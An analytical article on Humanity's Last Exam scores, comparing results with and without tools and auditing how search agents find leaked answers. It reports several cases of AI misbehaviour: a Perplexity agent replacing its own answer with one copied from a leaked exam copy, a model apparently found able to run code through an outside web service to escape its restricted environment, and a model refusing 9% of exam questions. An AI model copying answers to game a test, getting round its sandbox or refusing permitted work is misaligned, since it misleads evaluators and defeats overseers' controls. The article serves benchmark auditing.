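# Tool use, web search and leaked answers in Humanity's Last Exam scores

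## How the exam was built and the ways a model can get an answer right

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a public set of 2,500 expert-written questions for testing large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, released the first version in January 2025. By then the leading models scored above 90% on MMLU, an older exam covering many academic subjects, so its scores no longer distinguished between them. On HLE, OpenAI's GPT-4o got 2.7% of the questions right and its stronger o1 model got 8.0%.

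Developers now quote HLE scores in two forms when they launch models. The no-tools score is the share of questions a model answers correctly without search, code or other outside help. The with-tools score is the share it answers correctly with tools such as web search, page reading and code execution. The with-tools score is usually higher, but the questions and answers have been online since 2025, so a model that searches the web can come across the answers.

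### Writing and grading the questions

The organisers describe their method in a *Nature* paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). Nearly 1,000 people at more than 500 institutions in 50 countries contributed, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. The 50 best questions earned $5,000 each and the next 500 earned $500 each. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author.

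The submission system first tested every question on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus two more OpenAI models if the question had no image. A question with a short written answer went forward only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could still go forward if one model got it right, since that might be luck. Contributors made about 70,000 attempts, and roughly 13,000 questions passed this test. Reviewers with graduate degrees then scored and refined these in two rounds, which left about 6,000 candidates. The organisers and trained experts approved the public questions from this group and withheld a private set to check later whether models had overfitted to the public one. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) announced 3,000 public questions, which later revisions cut to 2,700 and then to 2,500.

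This procedure lowered the first scores, because the organisers selected questions that those models got wrong. It also let some mistakes through. Reviewers spent three to five minutes on each question and did not have to check a solution that would take longer. After two audits, the organisers estimated that experts disagree with 15.4% of the answers in the answer key.

Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam. Most of the rest covers biology and medicine, computer science, physics, the humanities and social sciences, chemistry and engineering. About 24% of the questions are multiple-choice, with five or more options, and the others require a short exact answer. One published example is about hummingbirds, which have a pair of small oval sesamoid bones (bones that lie within a tendon) in the sheet of tendon that anchors a tail muscle. The question is "How many paired tendons are supported by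 this sesamoid bone?", and the answer is a single number.

The organisers grade responses with another language model, o3-mini, a small OpenAI model. They instruct it to extract the final answer from a response and compare it with the reference answer, allowing for equivalent forms and small numerical differences. It must not solve the problem itself or argue for a different answer. A correct answer therefore receives the same mark whether it comes from knowledge of hummingbird anatomy, from finding the right paper or from a lucky guess at a small number.

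### What "non-searchable" meant

The rules for contributors called for questions that were "precise, unambiguous, solvable and non-searchable". The last condition was narrower than it sounds, according to the reviewers' instructions, which Phan and colleagues reprint in an appendix. In the first round, a question that a web search could answer scored zero. In the second, a question "easily found online" scored 3 on a scale where 5 meant good enough to include, with a note that this referred to a simple search and that "Research papers/journals/books are fine". Contributors could also combine published findings into a new question, as long as the combination was not trivial.

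So a question whose answer is in an obscure journal article met the rule from the start, and nothing in the rule makes it cheating for a model to find that article. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently, calls the questions "Google-proof" on its *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard*. That description is fair for a quick lookup but too strong for an hour of searching the literature. Search should help much less with the questions that contributors drew from their own laboratory experience.

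Under the same line of the rubric, reviewers were to mark down questions that were hard only because they needed a calculator or a program, since the models under test had neither. This probably limits how much code alone can raise a score, but a program can still help with a problem that a person could solve by reasoning.

On April 3, 2025, the organisers finished revising the exam to remove searchable questions, according to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, the exam's leaderboard page. They looked for questions that a model answered correctly with search tools but incorrectly without them. People then checked each of these by hand and removed the ones that were easy to find on the web. The organisers also deleted questions with errors that outsiders had reported, and replaced some of the removed questions from a reserve pool. The drop from 2,700 to 2,500 questions is therefore a net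 figure and doesn't show how many were searchable.

The purge could only catch what its search models could find. The organisers used search versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and Perplexity's Sonar models. A much stronger agent already existed. In February 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) reported 26.6% on HLE for a system that could browse the web for many minutes and run Python code, against 3.3% for GPT-4o and 9.1% for o1. Some of that lead came from a better underlying model, so the gap does not measure search alone. Still, any question that the stronger agent could answer by browsing at length, but the weaker models could not, would have passed the purge.

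The organisers add that leading models scored about the same before and after. Published figures fit this. OpenAI reported 4.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 9.1% for o1 on an early version with over 3,000 questions, and the organisers reported 4.1% and 8.0% on the final version. However, I would expect similar scores anyway from models that were not searching.

Scale's leaderboard tests models without tools, and removing questions that such models mostly failed could hardly lower their scores. Comparing a search-enabled model's scores before and after the removal would be more informative, but neither the *Nature* paper nor the leaderboard includes that comparison.

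### Seven routes to a correct answer

The table lists the ways a model can arrive at the right answer and the score to which each can contribute.

| Route | No-tools score | With-tools score |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling a fact | Yes | Yes |
| Reasoning | Yes | Yes |
| Calculating with code | No | Yes |
| Legitimate research | No | Yes |
| Finding the leaked answer during the test | No | Yes |
| Having seen the question or answer in training | Yes | Yes |
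| Guessing | Yes | Yes |

A model can sometimes get the same question right in several ways. Another published example defines a random walk on pairs of neighbouring points in a network. The model has to identify which of five classes of network always make every pair equally likely in the long run. It can prove the result, or use code to simulate the walk on a few small networks and rule out the classes that fail. It can also guess a letter, with one chance in five of being right.

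Guessing matters most for low scores. If every multiple-choice question had five options, blind guessing on them would add 4.8 points to a score (a fifth of the 24% of questions that are multiple-choice). GPT-4o's 2.7% is lower than that, probably because the filter kept questions on which the models of the time preferred a wrong option. The organisers warn against treating small changes near zero as progress.

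Reasoning depends on how much computing a model uses. When the organisers sorted the answers of six reasoning models by length, accuracy rose with each doubling in length up to about 16,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) and then fell. Harder questions may draw longer answers, so the fall does not necessarily mean that longer thinking does harm. A model that searches usually also takes more steps and processes more text, so a gain with tools can come partly from the extra computing.

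Leaked answers reach a model in two ways. Training contamination occurs when the data a model learned from includes test questions or answers. The *Nature* paper lists models released after HLE separately because their developers had access to the exam. Search-time contamination occurs when a model retrieves pages derived from the exam during the test, such as copies of its questions and answers. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) found that three Perplexity agents retrieved such copies for about 3% of HLE questions.

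The organisers had taken precautions against both kinds of contamination. They put the official copy behind an access gate on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models. They also included a canary string, fixed text that lets developers spot the exam and drop it from their training data. But anyone with access can upload the questions again. Han and colleagues found ungated copies from third parties, some of whom had removed the canary string. A search agent can open such a copy during a test, and a developer's web crawler can collect it for training, which turning off search during the test doesn't prevent.

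The line between research and leakage is harder to draw than the table suggests. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, distinguish three grades of leak:

- **Benchmark metadata:** the search results include addresses that point to the exam or to sites that host test questions.
- **Question context:** a retrieved page contains the question's wording or highly specific context, without the answer.
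- **Explicit answer:** a retrieved page contains both the question and its answer.

The last is plainly a leak. The middle grade is debatable for HLE because Wang and colleagues include in it the original article on which a question was based. HLE's reviewers allowed questions based on research papers, and Han and colleagues' definition would exclude such an article if it is older than the exam, since it can't be derived from it. An auditor using Wang and colleagues' broader definition will report more contamination from the same search logs.

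When the reference answer to a question is wrong, a model can get the mark by copying the answer key but not by solving the problem correctly.

### Sampling margins and the text-only subset

Even without leaks, a score on 2,500 questions is an estimate of how a model would do on all questions of that kind. The usual 95% margin for a share *p* of correct answers on *n* questions is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

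For a model that gets half of the 2,500 questions right, the margin of error is about two percentage points either way. Scale Labs lists its top score as 54.80 ± 1.94. The margin is smaller for scores near zero, and GPT-4o's is only 0.6 points. It reflects chance in which questions were chosen, and doesn't account for wrong reference answers or leaked answers.

Scale cautiously ranks one model above another only when their intervals do not overlap, which for scores near 50% requires a difference of almost four points. When two runs use the same questions, the margin of error for the difference depends on how often the runs disagree. Suppose tools let a model solve 300 questions it had missed, but it now misses 100 it had solved. The net gain is 8 points, with a margin of about 1.5. Someone who sees only the two totals cannot calculate this margin and has to allow a wider one, about 2.8 points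 for scores near 50%.

Scores can also differ because they come from different sets of questions. The text-only subset consists of the 2,158 HLE questions without an image. Artificial Analysis uses only these so that it can compare models that read images with models that do not. At first the choice made little difference, with o1 scoring 8.0% on the full set and 7.8% on the subset. Recent systems usually score higher on the subset. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* (2026), which collects developers' own figures, lists Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 at 54.0% on the full set and 55.5% on the subset.

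xAI's Grok 4 Heavy scored 44.4% on the full set and 50.7% on the text-only questions. If both scores come from the same setup, the system answered only about 5% of the image questions correctly. The 6.3-point difference is about three times the sampling margin, so comparing a text-only score with tools to a full-set score without them can make tools look much more useful than they are.

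## Scores with and without tools, and which should count

The simplest way to see what tools add is to test one model with and without them on the same questions. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it reported 25.4% on HLE without tools and 38.6% with web search and code. The tool gap (the with-tools score minus the no-tools score) was 13.2 percentage points.

Other developers have published similar pairs since then. R&D World (2026) collected those for GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview from launch documents, and LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools* quotes DeepSeek's pair from the DeepSeek model card. The Kimi K3 pair comes from Moonshot AI's model card, and the pairs for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1. Google publicly reported the with-tools scores for the two Gemini models, and Zoom collected them in its *Humanity's Last Exam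 Leaderboard for Agents with Tools*. A dash means that the published table gives only the label "with tools".

| Model | Date | Tools | No tools | With tools | Tool gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Search, code | 25.4% | 38.6% | 13.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Nov 2025 | Search, code | 37.5% | 45.8% | 8.3 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | Feb 2026 | Search, code | 48.4% | 53.4% | 5.0 |
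| Claude Mythos Preview | Apr 2026 | Search, page reading, code | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | Apr 2026 | – | 41.4% | 52.2% | 10.8 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | "General tools" | 43.5% | 56.0% | 12.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | – | 56.6% | 63.6% | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | Aug 2026 | – | 42.7% | 60.0% | 17.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Sept 2026 | Search, page reading, code | 60.9% | 65.0% | 4.1 |

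Not every launch includes both scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives 57.2% with tools and no figure without them. Google DeepMind left HLE out of its results table for Gemini 4. Moonshot AI reported 70.0% with tools for Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, according to LLM Reference. Readers can't tell from a with-tools score alone whether a higher number comes from a better model or from better searching.

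### Two ways to measure the gain

Tools recovered a net 18% of the questions that each model missed without them. Grok 4 missed 74.6% of the questions without tools and gained 13.2 percentage points with them (13.2 divided by 74.6 is 18%). Mythos Preview missed 43.2%, and tools recovered the same share. As a percentage of the no-tools score, the gain fell from 52% for Grok 4 to 14% for Mythos Preview in nine months, but Grok 4 had far more room to improve.

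The two measures diverge for a purely arithmetical reason. If *p* is the no-tools score and tools recover a fixed share *r* of the misses, then

$$\text{tool gap} = r(1-p), \qquad \text{relative gain} = \frac{r(1-p)}{p}$$

With *r* fixed at 18%, the relative gain is 53% for a model with Grok 4's no-tools score and 14% for one with Mythos Preview's, even though the tools are equally effective. Relative gain is therefore a poor way to compare models of different strength.

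The share of misses recovered is a better measure, but it varies across models. It is 30% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, 22% for Kimi K3 and about 10% for Gemini 3 Deep Think and Fable 5.1. Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot model, rose from 30.1% without tools to 50.2% with them, according to Wizwand's *Reasoning & General on HLE Full*, which is 29% of its misses. A model that knows fewer facts probably has more misses that a search can fix. Better search tools or leaked answers would also raise the share, and DeepSeek's card does not describe its tools.

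Wrong reference answers also distort this measure. If no model could score on the 15.4% of questions whose reference answers experts dispute, the highest possible score would be 84.6%, and tools would have recovered 22% of the points still available to Grok 4 and 28% of those still available to Mythos Preview. This correction is rough, because some disputed answers may be right and a model can make the same mistake as the answer key, but it shows that the matching 18% figures are partly a coincidence.

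### How much of the rise appears without tools

In May 2025, Google DeepMind listed no-tools scores of 17.8% for its Gemini 2.5 Pro and 20.3% for OpenAI's o3. Sixteen months later, Fable 5.1 scored 60.9% without tools.

Between Grok 4 and Fable 5.1, the with-tools score rose by 26.4 points and the no-tools score by 35.5. Tools therefore cannot account for the rise, since models improved more without them. Mixing the two types of score exaggerates progress. For example, the rise from Grok 4 without tools to Fable 5.1 with tools is 39.6 points.

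Grok 4 and Fable 5.1 come from different companies with different test procedures, but the pattern also holds within Anthropic and within Moonshot. From Claude Opus 4.5 to Fable 5.1, Anthropic's score rose by 30.1 points without tools and 21.8 with them. From Kimi K2.5 to Kimi K3, Moonshot's rose by 13.4 points without tools and 5.8 with them. OpenAI's two scores rose almost equally from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, by 6.9 and 6.7 points.

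The top score in Scale Labs' own tests has also risen, from below 10% when the exam came out to 54.80% now. Leaked answers found by search can't explain this rise, though answers in the training data could.

With-tools scores may have risen more slowly because they are closer to the limit set by wrong reference answers. Newer models may also need no tools for some questions that older models could answer only by looking up facts, which would raise no-tools scores but not with-tools scores and so shrink the gap.

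### What else changes along with the tools

Developers usually turn on several tools at once. Google's method note for Gemini 3 Deep Think, for example, describes using both search and code. None of the pairs above separates the effect of search from that of code, so some of the gain could come from calculation. Other settings can also change. The footnotes to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* list one value of top-p, which controls how varied a model's word choices are, for HLE without tools and a different one for tasks where the model acts as an agent.

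The amount of text a model can process may matter more. With tools, Mythos Preview could use up to 3 million tokens per question, condensing its earlier work every 50,000 tokens to keep going, according to a summary of its system card. The run without tools was reasoning only, so some of the 7.9-point gap between the two runs could come from working longer.

For Fable 5.1, Anthropic capped the runs with and without tools at 1 million tokens each and did not let the model condense its work. This comparison is fairer, and the gap is smaller, but the cap may not explain the smaller gap because Fable 5.1 also started from a higher score. The two runs can also use different numbers of tokens under the same cap, since reading web pages uses tokens. Anthropic also plots each score against the average cost per question at several levels of effort, so readers can compare the two settings at equal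 cost.

Zoom's leaderboard shows roughly how much extra computing can add to the score of a model that already has tools. Several developers sell a version of a model that uses more computing on each question. Grok 4 Heavy, for instance, runs several agents in parallel on the same problem.

| Model | Standard, with tools | Heavier version, with tools | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 / Grok 4 Heavy | 38.6% | 44.4% | 5.8 |
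| GPT-5 / GPT-5 Pro | 35.2% | 42.0% | 6.8 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking / Pro | 45.5% | 50.0% | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.4 / GPT-5.4 Pro | 52.1% | 58.7% | 6.6 |
| GPT-5.5 / GPT-5.5 Pro | 52.2% | 57.2% | 5.0 |
| Muse Spark / Contemplating | 50.4% | 58.4% | 8.0 |

These differences are about as large as the gaps between recent Claude models' scores with and without tools. The heavier versions may differ in other ways too, so the table does not perfectly isolate the effect of computing. Still, it would be a mistake to credit search with the whole gain when the with-tools run also had more computing.

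Grok 4 scored 25.4% without tools, while the highest score from the same launch was Grok 4 Heavy's 50.7%. Only 13.2 points of that 25.3-point gap come from giving Grok 4 tools. Another 5.8 come from switching to Heavy, and 6.3 come from dropping the image questions.

Reported tool gaps can differ even for the same model. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are one model with different safeguards. At launch, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 scored 59.0% without tools and 64.5% with them, a gap of 5.5 points. Anthropic's September system card gives 57.8% and 63.8% for both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a gap of 6.0 points. Moonshot's card lists 53.3% and 63.0% for Fable 5, a gap of 9.7 points.

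Refusals may explain part of this variation. In a test by Artificial Analysis, Fable 5 refused 9% of HLE questions because of its safeguards and still scored 53%, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Artificial Analysis lists 55.5% for a version in which Claude Opus 4.8 answers when Fable 5 refuses. With this much variation between testers, a difference of two or three points between two models' tool gaps means little.

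### The case for no-tools scores

Scale Labs and Artificial Analysis both rank models without tools. The main argument for doing so is that the score then doesn't depend on which search engine the developer used, how many pages the model could open or whether one of those pages contained the answer. Scale also says the exam should measure "depth of reasoning" and "breadth of knowledge", and a model that can look things up needs to know less.

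Turning tools off doesn't make all scores comparable. Anthropic reported 46.9% without tools for Claude Opus 4.7, according to the AI directory There's An AI For That. Scale measured 36.20% for the same model, according to Wikipedia's article on the exam. The 10.7-point gap is larger than the 7.8 points Opus 4.7 gained from tools in Anthropic's tests. Different effort settings are a likely cause. A no-tools leaderboard is most useful when one organisation runs every model under the same rules, and its scores should not be mixed with those reported by developers.

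In *Nature*, Katherine Collins and Joshua Tenenbaum make a stricter objection to tools, arguing that searching during a test undermines it. Their argument is persuasive if the aim is to find out what a model knows, but less so if it is to find out which questions an AI system can answer, since search is a normal part of such systems.

### The case for with-tools scores

Zoom gives that second aim as a reason for its own leaderboard. It complains that Scale and others leave out tools, which gives people a false idea of the best results. When Zoom asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for the record on HLE, all three got it wrong. Its leaderboard keeps full-set and text-only results apart, excludes unofficial subsets and marks systems whose developers mention filtering out leaked answers. Zoom also has a commercial interest in the results because it sells AI products. Its own agent scored 53.0%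 in December 2025, ahead of every earlier full-set result on the list.

Separating scores with and without tools helps prevent misleading comparisons. The website There's An AI For That ranks Kimi K2.6, at 54.0% with tools, above Opus 4.7, at 46.9% without tools. Opus 4.7 scored 54.7% with tools, which would have put it slightly ahead.

But Zoom relies on developers' own reports, and the systems in those reports are not always the ones that customers use. Moonshot AI warns in *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking* that its chat mode has fewer tools and allows fewer rounds of tool use, so it may not reproduce the benchmark scores. OpenAI notes that its research set-up can give slightly different output from ChatGPT. OpenAI also reports the highest score at any effort setting, whereas Anthropic normally averages five runs at maximum effort. Developers can also revise scores after checking for leaks,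 as Anthropic (2026) did when it cut Claude Opus 4.6's with-tools score from 53.1% to 53.0%.

Han and colleagues at Scale AI object that a closed-book exam is the wrong test of search. A fact can be hard to recall but easy to find. Finding an obscure paper still takes skill, but a with-tools score mixes that skill with what the model learned in training.

Results from BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, support the objection. In OpenAI's launch table, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 score similarly on BrowseComp, at 91.5% and 90.8%. On HLE with tools, however, Astra is 6.4 points behind. An earlier comparison, between GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, includes HLE scores both with and without tools. The two models are almost level on BrowseComp, at 84.4% and 84.3%, but Opus 4.8 leads by 5.7 points on HLE with tools and by 8.4 without them. In that case, the with-tools ranking seems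 to reflect what the models could do without searching.

The no-tools score from a single tester is better for tracking models over time. A with-tools score is more informative about a complete system, but only if the developer also publishes the no-tools score, the tools and the computing limits.

### Forecasts and replacement tests

Whether a forecast comes true can depend on which type of score is counted. According to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*, the exam's creators thought that models could plausibly reach 50% by the end of 2025. With tools, GPT-5.2 Pro reached 50.0% that December and Zoom's agent 53.0%. The record without tools was much lower. Fortune (2025) had reported a new high of 37.5% for Gemini 3 Pro in November. Live Science treated Deep Think's 48.4% without tools as the record in February 2026, although several scores with tools were already higher.

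In February 2025, after OpenAI released its deep research agent, Fortune (2025) quoted a bolder forecast from a note saying that HLE could be "saturated within the next 12 months". A year later, the best scores were still around 50%, with or without tools.

Forecasting questions now tend to specify a source. Good Judgment Open's *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026) uses the HLE column of a dashboard run by the Center for AI Safety. On February 2, 2026, Gemini 3 Pro had the top score there, 38.3%. This is close to the model's 37.5% without tools and well below its 45.8% with them, so the question appears to be about no-tools scores.

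Octagon AI's *Highest score on Humanity's Last Exam before Dec 31, 2026?* covers a prediction market on whether any model will reach 60%, as verified on a Center for AI Safety website. In May 2026, Octagon AI gave 44.7% and 46.4% as the highest scores, although Anthropic had reported 64.7% with tools for Mythos Preview six weeks earlier. Who runs the test also matters, because Fable 5.1 has passed 60% without tools in Anthropic's own test, but no model has done so on Scale's leaderboard.

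Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists HLE among its "legacy" evaluations. The firm's current intelligence index instead uses HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 questions split evenly between reasoning and knowledge. Models answer these without tools, and the result makes up 10% of the index. HLE-Diamond was probably created partly to remove doubtful questions, since its name recalls GPQA Diamond, a subset of an older science test chosen for reliable answers.

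The Center for AI Safety maintains another version, HLE-Rolling, which it updates with corrections from the community. In the September 2026 release, the organisers also replaced some easy questions with harder ones from their held-out set. They intend HLE-Rolling to replace the original exam once models reach that exam's "noise ceiling", the point at which errors in the answer key hide further progress.

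## Experiments and log audits on leaked answers found by search

Leaked answers can account for part of the gap between scores with and without tools. Researchers have estimated how much by blocking sites that carry the answers and by checking search logs for questions where an agent retrieved a leaked copy.

### Blocking Hugging Face

Han and colleagues used both methods in May and June 2025 on three Perplexity search agents: Sonar Pro, Sonar Reasoning Pro and Sonar Deep Research. They chose Perplexity because its API let them block sites, restrict searches to chosen sites and filter pages by date.

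They recorded the address of every page an agent retrieved and flagged a question if any address appeared to point to a copy of HLE on Hugging Face. They flagged about 3.4% of questions for each agent: 84 of 2,500 for Sonar Pro, 86 of 2,497 for Sonar Reasoning Pro and 80 of 2,379 for Sonar Deep Research. In one log, Sonar Deep Research worked out its own answer, found a different one in an ungated copy of the exam and submitted the copied answer.

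Sonar Pro scored over 10 points higher on flagged questions than on the others, and Sonar Deep Research scored about 20 points higher. The flagged questions could have been easier, so the gaps don't prove that the copies helped. Han and colleagues therefore ran the same questions again with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy on them fell by about 15 points, which differences in difficulty can't explain.

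The effect on the whole exam is much smaller, because it applies only to the flagged questions:

$$0.034 \times 15 \text{ points} \approx 0.5 \text{ points}$$

The 15-point fall on flagged questions amounts to about 13 of the 2,500 questions. Each agent had only about 80 flagged questions, so chance could move that fall by roughly 10 points either way, which gives a range of about 0.2 to 0.9 points on the overall score. Even if an agent answered every flagged question correctly only because it found a leaked copy, the effect on its overall score would be 3.4 points.

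### Five search conditions

Han and colleagues also ran the whole exam under five search conditions.

| Condition | What the agent could retrieve | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Any page | The normal score with search |
| No search | Nothing | What the model can answer alone |
| Hugging Face blocked | Any page not on Hugging Face | How much of the score depends on that site |
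| Hugging Face only | Only pages on Hugging Face | How far that site alone could raise the score |
| Date limit | Pages dated before the exam's release | How much older material helps |

Search roughly tripled Sonar Deep Research's score on HLE. Blocking Hugging Face lowered scores modestly, and far less than turning search off did. Perplexity reported 21.1% for its deep research agent in February 2025, according to Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools*. If the default score in the experiment was similar, search added about 14 points, and the half point from Hugging Face copies was about 4% of that gain.

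With the date limit on, scores stayed well above those without search and those with Hugging Face only. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from pages that existed before the exam and can't be copies of it. But scores were lower than in the default condition, most visibly for Sonar Deep Research on HLE, so newer pages also helped. These may have included leaked copies on other sites, papers and blog posts that reprint example questions, or new research that an agent could use legitimately, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

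The date filter also makes mistakes, since it relies on Perplexity's date information for each page. It can let through a leaked copy with no date, which would make leakage look smaller than it is. If it wrongly removes older pages, the score falls for a reason unrelated to leaks. The lower score under the date limit therefore suggests that the half-point estimate may be too low, but it can't be used as a second estimate.

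### Why the half-point estimate could be wrong

The published code uses a crude method to find copies: it checks whether a web address contains both "huggingface" and the lowercase letters "hle". It would miss a copy filed under the exam's full name, and one labelled "HLE" in capitals unless an earlier step had converted the address to lowercase. It would also wrongly flag a Hugging Face page with "athlete" in its address. Most importantly, it ignores every other site. An agent that lost access to Hugging Face could have found the same answer elsewhere, in which case the 15-point fall understates how much the leak helped.

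Counting every mark lost when Hugging Face was blocked as a copied answer could also overstate the copying. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested six models on a version of BrowseComp with a fixed library of documents. With every document that supported the right answer removed, the models found the answer to 6.2% of the questions on average in four attempts, compared with 26.1% with no search at all. Unhelpful search results apparently drew the models away from answers they could have given from memory. Blocking Hugging Face might have the same effect on some questions, though probably a smaller one, since the agents could still search the rest of the web.

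The estimate may also not apply to other agents. Han and colleagues found that Claude, Gemini and OpenAI agents almost never retrieved a Hugging Face link, perhaps because their tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews. Those tests were in 2025, and newer agents may be able to read the previews.

### Checking the logs for actual answers

An address shows that an agent may have come near a leaked answer. It doesn't show that the answer was on the page. Wang and colleagues looked for their three grades of leak separately:

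- **Benchmark metadata:** a program compares the addresses in the search results with a list of patterns. These include Hugging Face datasets, GitHub, "HLE" and even common words such as "test" and "question".
- **Question context:** a program finds the longest stretch of text that a retrieved page shares with the question, and divides its length by the length of the question.
- **Explicit answer:** another language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, reads the retrieved text. It reports a leak only if the text contains a long word-for-word part of the question together with the reference answer.

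Wang and colleagues count the original article behind a question as a leak even if its wording differs from the question's, but the check for question context would miss such an article.

People checked the explicit-answer results on two other medical exams. On 160 questions from one exam, the detector had no false positives and found 83% of the leaks. On the other, about 95% of the leaks it flagged were real.

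The main agent was Tongyi DeepResearch, an open model from Alibaba whose searches and page visits the researchers could see in full. For HLE, they tested it on 149 biology and chemistry questions from a subset already checked for errors. The agent answered 23 correctly without search and 37 with it. The table breaks down the search run by what the agent retrieved.

| Most serious leak retrieved | Questions | Correct answers |
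|---|---|---|
| None | 77 | 16 |
| Benchmark metadata | 66 | 18 |
| Question context | 3 | 0 |
| Explicit answer | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 149 | 37 |

The three explicit answers can account for at most 3 of the 14 extra correct answers, or 2.0 of the 9.4 percentage points gained. Their contribution could be smaller, because the agent might have answered some of those three questions correctly without them.

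The logs suggest that the agent used the leaked answers. It found an explicit answer at five search steps. Its provisional answer was correct before one of those steps and after all five. In a statistical model of all the logs, the agent's estimated chance of reaching the right answer at any given step was about nine times higher once it had seen an explicit answer. The 95% interval is wide, from 2.5 to 32, because there were so few cases.

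### The "up to 4%" figure

The agent retrieved an explicit answer on three of 149 HLE questions. If all three answers are marked wrong, its score falls from 24.8% to 22.8%. Wang and colleagues give the HLE questions as the example for their conclusion that search-time contamination can inflate performance by up to 4%, but the counts do not support that figure, because 4% of 149 is six questions.

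The 4% probably comes from comparing the overall score of 24.8% with the 20.8% on questions where the agent retrieved no leak of any grade. That comparison treats the higher score on the remaining questions as inflation, but for 18 of the 21 correct answers on those questions, the only sign of a leak was a suspicious web address, which could belong to any page with "test" in its name. The two groups of questions may also differ in difficulty, and the 8.4-point gap between their scores (29.2% and 20.8%) is within the margin of error of about 14 points.

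The two-point ceiling is uncertain as well. Three leaks in 149 questions is a rate of 2.0%, but a sample this small is compatible with rates from about 0.4% to 6%. The detector also misses some leaks. The questions cover only part of the exam, and Wang and colleagues ran only one search agent on them, Tongyi DeepResearch.

Agents can differ widely in how often they find leaked answers. On 100 questions from MedQA, an older medical exam, Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60. Step Deep Research did so for 9, and Valyu, which appears to draw on more restricted sources, did so for none. The Gemini agent scored 97% without search and 99% with it, so leaked answers could have added little to its score.

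The same reasoning applies to HLE. A leaked answer adds a mark only when the model would otherwise have got the question wrong. If *q* is the share of questions with a leaked answer and *p* is the model's accuracy on those questions without the leak, then

$$\text{maximum inflation} = q(1-p)$$

If a model finds leaked answers to 3.4% of the questions and could have answered 20% of those without help, the leaks add at most 2.7 percentage points to its score. If it could have answered 60% of them, the leaks add at most 1.4 points. Better models therefore gain less from leaks, unless they also find more of them.

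Search agents may well find more leaked answers to HLE as the exam ages. On MedMCQA, a medical exam from 2022, Tongyi DeepResearch retrieved explicit answers for 24% of the questions. HLE may never reach that rate, because many websites reprint medical exam questions for students, but copies of HLE have also spread since 2025.

### Gates, canary strings and blocklists

Access gates protect only the official dataset, but the leaks in the Perplexity tests came from copies that other people had posted. Han and colleagues asked for several of these copies to be removed or gated. They also expect more capable agents to get past simple gates.

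A search tool could also reject any page that contains the exam's canary string, but some of the copies no longer have it.

Blocklists work on any site the tester knows about. Anthropic says in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that its search and page-reading tools reject any web address that matches a list of text patterns. The list covers whole sites, such as Hugging Face and several homework-help services, as well as individual papers, code repositories, social media posts and a discussion thread.

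The list grew from just over 50 patterns to just over 70 in less than six weeks. The September version, which Anthropic published with Claude Fable 5.1, adds web archives, code search engines, a translation service and several Hugging Face mirrors. A model could use any of these to read a blocked page under a different address. Some July entries, including the preprint that introduced HLE, are missing from the printed September list, so the two lists may not show everything the filters blocked.

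A list of blocked addresses always lags behind new leaks, because someone has to find a leak before adding it. For BrowseComp, Anthropic also blocks any page that contains the test's name, whatever its address. A similar filter could look for the full name "Humanity's Last Exam", but the abbreviation "HLE" would be hard to use because its letters occur in ordinary words. Blocking Hugging Face and the web archives may also keep a model from legitimate sources, since these sites hold plenty of material unrelated to the exam.

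For Fable 5.1, Anthropic also limited the page reader to addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, for example in search results or as links on an earlier page. Anthropic made this change after it found in internal tests that a model could run its own code through an outside web service by building a suitable address. The model could then make any web request from outside its restricted environment, and a blocklist would not have stopped it.

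### Reviewing transcripts and regrading answers

As Anthropic's last check, another Claude model reads every transcript after the test and flags those where the tested model seems to have taken an answer from a source about HLE. Anthropic marks confirmed cases as wrong. This check can catch leaks on sites that nobody thought to block, but it can also miss cases. Anthropic says it made the small correction to Claude Opus 4.6's score after an improved check found three cases the original had missed.

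Marking these answers wrong can also lower a score by more than the leaks raised it. In one set of BrowseComp results for Opus 4.6, the improved check flagged 11 answers. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran the questions, and the model still got 8 right. Marking all 11 wrong would have removed almost four times as many marks as the leaks had added. The proportion could be different on HLE, where Anthropic's stated policy is to regrade flagged answers without rerunning the questions. This policy may make its HLE scores with tools slightly too low, while any leaks the reviewer missed make them too high.

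Wang and colleagues would prefer to run all agents in a closed environment with the same fixed collection of sources. That would make comparisons fairer and keep out known copies of the exam. But it would test a narrower skill than searching the open web, and someone would have to decide in advance which sources are needed to answer HLE's questions.

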